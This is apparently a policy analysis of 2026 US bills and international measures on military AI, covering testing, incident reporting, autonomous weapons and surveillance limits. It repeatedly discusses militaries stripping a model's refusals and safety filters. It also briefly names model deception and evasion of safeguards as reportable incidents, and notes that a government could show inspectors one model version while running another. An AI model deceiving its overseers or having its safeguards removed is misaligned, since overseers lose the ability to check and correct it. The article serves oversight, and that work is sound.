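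The secretary would also have to notify the armed services committees of both chambers 15 days before a deployment. The notice would summarise the tests, describe the main safeguards and identify the people accountable. In "extraordinary circumstances" the secretary could send it up to 48 hours after deployment, but the tests and the written approval would still have to come before deployment.

The notice has to summarise the tests, so testers would need to be nearly finished when the Pentagon sent it. If the Pentagon kept to Hegseth's 30-day target and engineers spent ten days editing the model, testers would have five days for 3,000 trials, or 600 a day. But the duty to notify Congress applies only to the first deployment of each category of application. After giving notice of one model that recommends targets, the Pentagon could apparently replace it with a modified version without sending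 a new notice.

The approving official would also work for the secretary, who would choose them and could pick Michael, an under secretary. Michael's waiver board could not set aside these eight requirements, because they would be statutory, but if chosen, he could still decide that a thin test was "appropriate". The committees could complain during the 15 days, but the notice rules give them no power to stop a deployment and give nobody outside the Pentagon a right to check the tests.

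### Reports of tampering

Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, would also require the Pentagon to add a clause to its AI contracts making suppliers report security incidents. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, a foreign attempt to access a model, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data, system prompts or safety filters. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model, such as deception or evasion of safeguards. The Pentagon would have to tell the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report or discovering an incident itself.

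The rule on tampering comes closest to covering the removal of safety restrictions. It applies to "unauthorized alteration" of safety filters and of model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. If an engineer switched off a targeting model's safety filter without authorization, the supplier would have to report it within three days of finding out. The rule would not require a report if the Pentagon had ordered the change, even though the model would behave the same way.

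The bill does not define whose authorisation counts. A supplier whose contract forbids edits might regard the Pentagon's edit as unauthorised, but the Pentagon is unlikely to agree, and it would issue the guidance on what suppliers must report. A short amendment could fix this by requiring notice to the committees whenever anyone weakens the safety training or filters of a model in high-consequence use, along with test results from before and after the change.

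The reports might also not reach some of the people who could use them. They would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, which is Michael's post, and the secretary would pass them to six named recipients. Those six do not include the Pentagon's test office or its inspector general, though the secretary could add them. The duty to report also applies only to suppliers of models the secretary has designated as "frontier", and suppliers can report only what they discover. Anthropic, for example, would rarely discover a fault in a copy of Claude it had already delivered.

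### Two contract limits as law

The bill would turn versions of Anthropic's two contested limits into law. It would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use autonomous weapons, with four exceptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only objects and not people
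- the interception of surface-to-air missiles
- non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

The secretary would have to certify that each excepted system had passed a legal review and realistic tests, and that its design allowed commanders to exercise human judgment.

Michael's two examples show how strict this is. His anti-drone laser would qualify if an operator could intervene. An autonomous defence against a hypersonic missile would qualify if the missile were aimed at a base, but perhaps not if aimed at a city, because the exception covers installations with personnel and platforms with people on board. The exception for surface-to-air missiles would not apply, since armies fire those at aircraft. Gillibrand presumably did not mean to protect bases better than cities, so this may be a drafting oversight. It also supports Michael's complaint that nobody can list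 every necessary exception in advance, though Congress can amend a list.

The bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to identify Americans in the United States across datasets, track them, map their contacts, score them as threats or keep files on them. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity, specific and credible threats to the armed forces, and people who consent. The Pentagon also could not use AI on purchased or leaked data for the "primary purpose" of getting around legal protections for Americans' information.

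These rules address much of Amodei's worry about purchased data, and they would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier's model it used. But like OpenAI's contract, they depend heavily on the Pentagon's purpose, so it could still defend a search for a foreigner's contacts that also turned up Americans. That defence would be much weaker once an analyst searched for one of those Americans by name.

A statute of this kind would also narrow what every "any lawful use" contract permits, without suppliers having to renegotiate. It would not make a model refuse a forbidden request, so the armed forces would still need logs and people to review them.

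### The Senate committee's defence bill

Gillibrand's proposal is a stand-alone bill, but Congress more often legislates on military matters through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets policy and authorises spending for most of the Pentagon's activities. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the act for the 2027 fiscal year on June 10, and took a milder approach to AI than Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

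The U.S. Senate committee would allow lethal autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But it would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

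Much of the committee's proposal repeats Directive 3000.09, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon has never clearly defined. But Hegseth could not rewrite these rules if they became law. The committee would also put the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons into law and add criteria for testing.

The draft would also make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That would partly fix a weakness in the office's present mandate, under which a cheap language model can go unexamined. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office might therefore lose the staff it needs for the new work.

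A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because a planner who notices that a school was wrongly cleared for attack has found the same fault that could later kill people. The record of targeting logic is less reliable when the system is a language model, since the model's written explanation may not describe what produced its answer, so the record of the data would be better evidence.

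The two Senate proposals differ most on weapons and surveillance:

| | S. 4656 | Senate committee's defence bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned, with four exceptions | Allowed, with human judgment and senior review |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in selecting targets or in launching | No AI in the decision to launch |
| Surveillance of Americans | Detailed ban | Less specific protection |
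| Testing | An under secretary or equivalent confirms it | Criteria in law, with a role for the test office |
| Incidents | Suppliers report to the Pentagon, which tells Congress | Repository of failures and near misses |

The nuclear provision has the longest history, and members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. The provision would still let the military use AI to choose nuclear targets. That is a considerable gap, because a president with only minutes to decide whether to launch may depend heavily on the options an AI system has prepared.

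Most of the committee's language comes from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on June 8. The Republican majority accepted that language into the draft, which also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force as the military uses more AI. Republican support for this text suggests that basic rules on human control are less partisan than the fight over Anthropic. The majority accepted those rules without Gillibrand's ban on autonomous weapons.

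The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), in the version the committee sent to the full Senate on June 15, addresses this subject in section 1647, on policy for autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. Other sections deal with insider threats at large AI contractors, competition in AI purchases, alternative models for the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and the sourcing of AI outputs. More competition and a wider choice of models would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one supplier, which both Michael and his critics want.

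The AI provisions that the Arms Control Association describes do not address militaries removing a model's refusals. A modified model could satisfy the rules on human responsibility, just as an unmodified one could, if an operator could supervise and stop it.

### From the summer bills to the December text

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, with what MeriTalk called sweeping provisions on AI, cybersecurity and other technology. Some of these provisions concern testing capacity. *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, a subcommittee draft from May, proposed a central repository of test facilities, including university and company facilities, and authority to set up regional test hubs. These measures could ease the shortage of people and places to test modified models, although the draft was about weapons and new technology in general.

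In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. Both chambers would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government use and modify a supplier's technical data for its own purposes. The provisions are part of legislation on the right to repair equipment and probably would not cover the weights of a commercial AI model. If they did, the Pentagon could more easily edit a model it had bought, without any matching duty to test the result.

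The House first voted down the terms for debating its bill, then passed it on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill failed on July 14, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. The negotiators therefore had to work from the House's bill and a Senate committee bill on which the full Senate had not voted.

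The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated NDAA text on December 8. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers published versions that day. The next day, Myers's *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (2026) described the text as a draft intended to rein in Hegseth. Both chambers still had to pass the bill before Trump could sign it.

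The House's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps several of the summer's ideas about testing:

| Section | Subject | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | Deputy directors of the Pentagon's test office; availability of its annual reports | – |
| 217 | Repository of test assets and regional test hubs | House subcommittee draft |
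| 218 | Alternative route for testing designated programmes | Section 211 of the Senate committee's bill |
| 234 | Pilot of automated data-security tools for AI systems | – |

Section 212 could give the test office some continuity through a deputy whose position rests on statute, since Hegseth chose the acting director himself. Annual reports also matter because they are one of the few ways outsiders learn that a weapon has done badly in its tests.

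No section heading in the bill's part on research and testing mentions human control over force, safety filters or refusals. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate committee's rules on human oversight, because the committee had put them in a later part, alongside cyber operations. Whether sections 1647 and 1653 survived is therefore unconfirmed. If they did, the Pentagon's rules on human judgment and senior review would no longer depend on who is defence secretary.

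### What supporters and critics want

Some supporters of regulation wanted Congress to do more through the defence bill. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for the bill to include "robust guardrails" that would make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin wrote separate bills. Gillibrand's bill would go furthest on nuclear targeting and is more specific about surveillance than the committee's.

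The best argument against writing detailed rules into law is that they can become outdated and are hard to change. Only Congress can update a statute, whereas a directive can be changed without it, and in 2026 the Senate could not agree to begin debating its annual defence bill. Gillibrand's possible gap over missile defence for cities shows how this could go wrong.

A directive is easy to change, so a defence secretary can weaken its rules without asking anyone. Congress could address this by passing a law that requires a test before use, a record, and a notice when safeguards are removed, while letting the Pentagon set the acceptable failure rates and the methods. These duties would not need revision for each new kind of model. They also would not forbid any particular weapon, so they might attract some of the Republicans who accepted the Reed and Coons text.

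### Rules outside the United States

A US law would not bind other countries' militaries. The main international efforts either exclude military AI, have no legal force, or deal with weapons that act without human involvement.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Whom | Who verifies it | Removal of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but not for purely military systems | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | EU and national authorities, for civilian uses | Excluded when the use is purely military |
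| "Manchester Compact" | No, still a proposal | G20 members, if they agree | Undecided; "independent checks" are one of its subjects | Not among its announced subjects |
| US and Chinese statements, November 2026 | No | The two governments, politically | Nobody | Not mentioned |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty in force | States that joined one | The parent convention has no inspectors | Not addressed |

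The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive AI law in force, but Article 2 excludes systems used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers modified models, so the Act would not apply if the French army removed a commercial model's refusals and used it only to analyse targets.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that also sells the original model to the public still has its ordinary duties for that model. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a military system comes under the Act if somebody uses it for civilian or police work, even temporarily. For example, if the French police borrowed the army's modified model for a criminal investigation, the military exclusion would not cover that use.

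The EU AI Act's recitals justify excluding military AI partly on the grounds that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. That is reasonable in principle, since armies fight outside the EU and alongside non-EU countries. But international law has no specific rules for military AI models, so most of the framework the EU defers to does not exist yet. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty, the first binding one, also excludes national defence.

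Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons, comes closer to covering the removal of refusals than any of these newer measures, though each state carries out its own reviews.

### Britain's proposed compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

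Military AI most lacks independent checks, so the compact could be valuable if it covered the armed forces. That seems unlikely at first, because Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, and the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, none of which is likely to let outsiders inspect a targeting system. Governments may agree more readily to disclose incidents, because they could share the type of failure without revealing the system.

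Britain's defence ministry already has mandatory rules for its own AI in JSP 936, and it could let an outside body audit them without waiting for other countries. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### The United States and China

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America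 (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Xi and President Biden made an earlier, firmer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment. The Senate committee's ban on AI in launch decisions would put much the same rule into American law, which would make it harder for a later president to abandon the American commitment.

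A written version of what Bessent described would still require little, because a human is involved even when an officer approves targets too quickly to check them. That would be true even if engineers had removed every refusal from the model that ranked the targets.

Verification would also be much harder than for missiles. Satellites can count silos, but a model is a file, and a government could show inspectors one version and run another. A digital fingerprint can prove that two files are identical, but inspectors would still need access to the computers the military uses in operations. Neither country would allow that at present.

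The two governments could more easily warn each other when something goes wrong. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents at an earlier summit in September. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, a prompt message that it had malfunctioned might prevent retaliation. The other side would have to believe the message, but it would not need to inspect any software.

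### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

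The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and most of its members want faster progress. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. Such resolutions are not binding. The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The treaty might still put some pressure on the others, although the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the landmine treaty.

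The experts' draft covers weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. It would limit what a military could connect a language model to, but it would not cover a model that only recommends targets to people. A government could therefore comply with the treaty and still give its officers a targeting model with its refusals removed, without testing what else had changed in the model.
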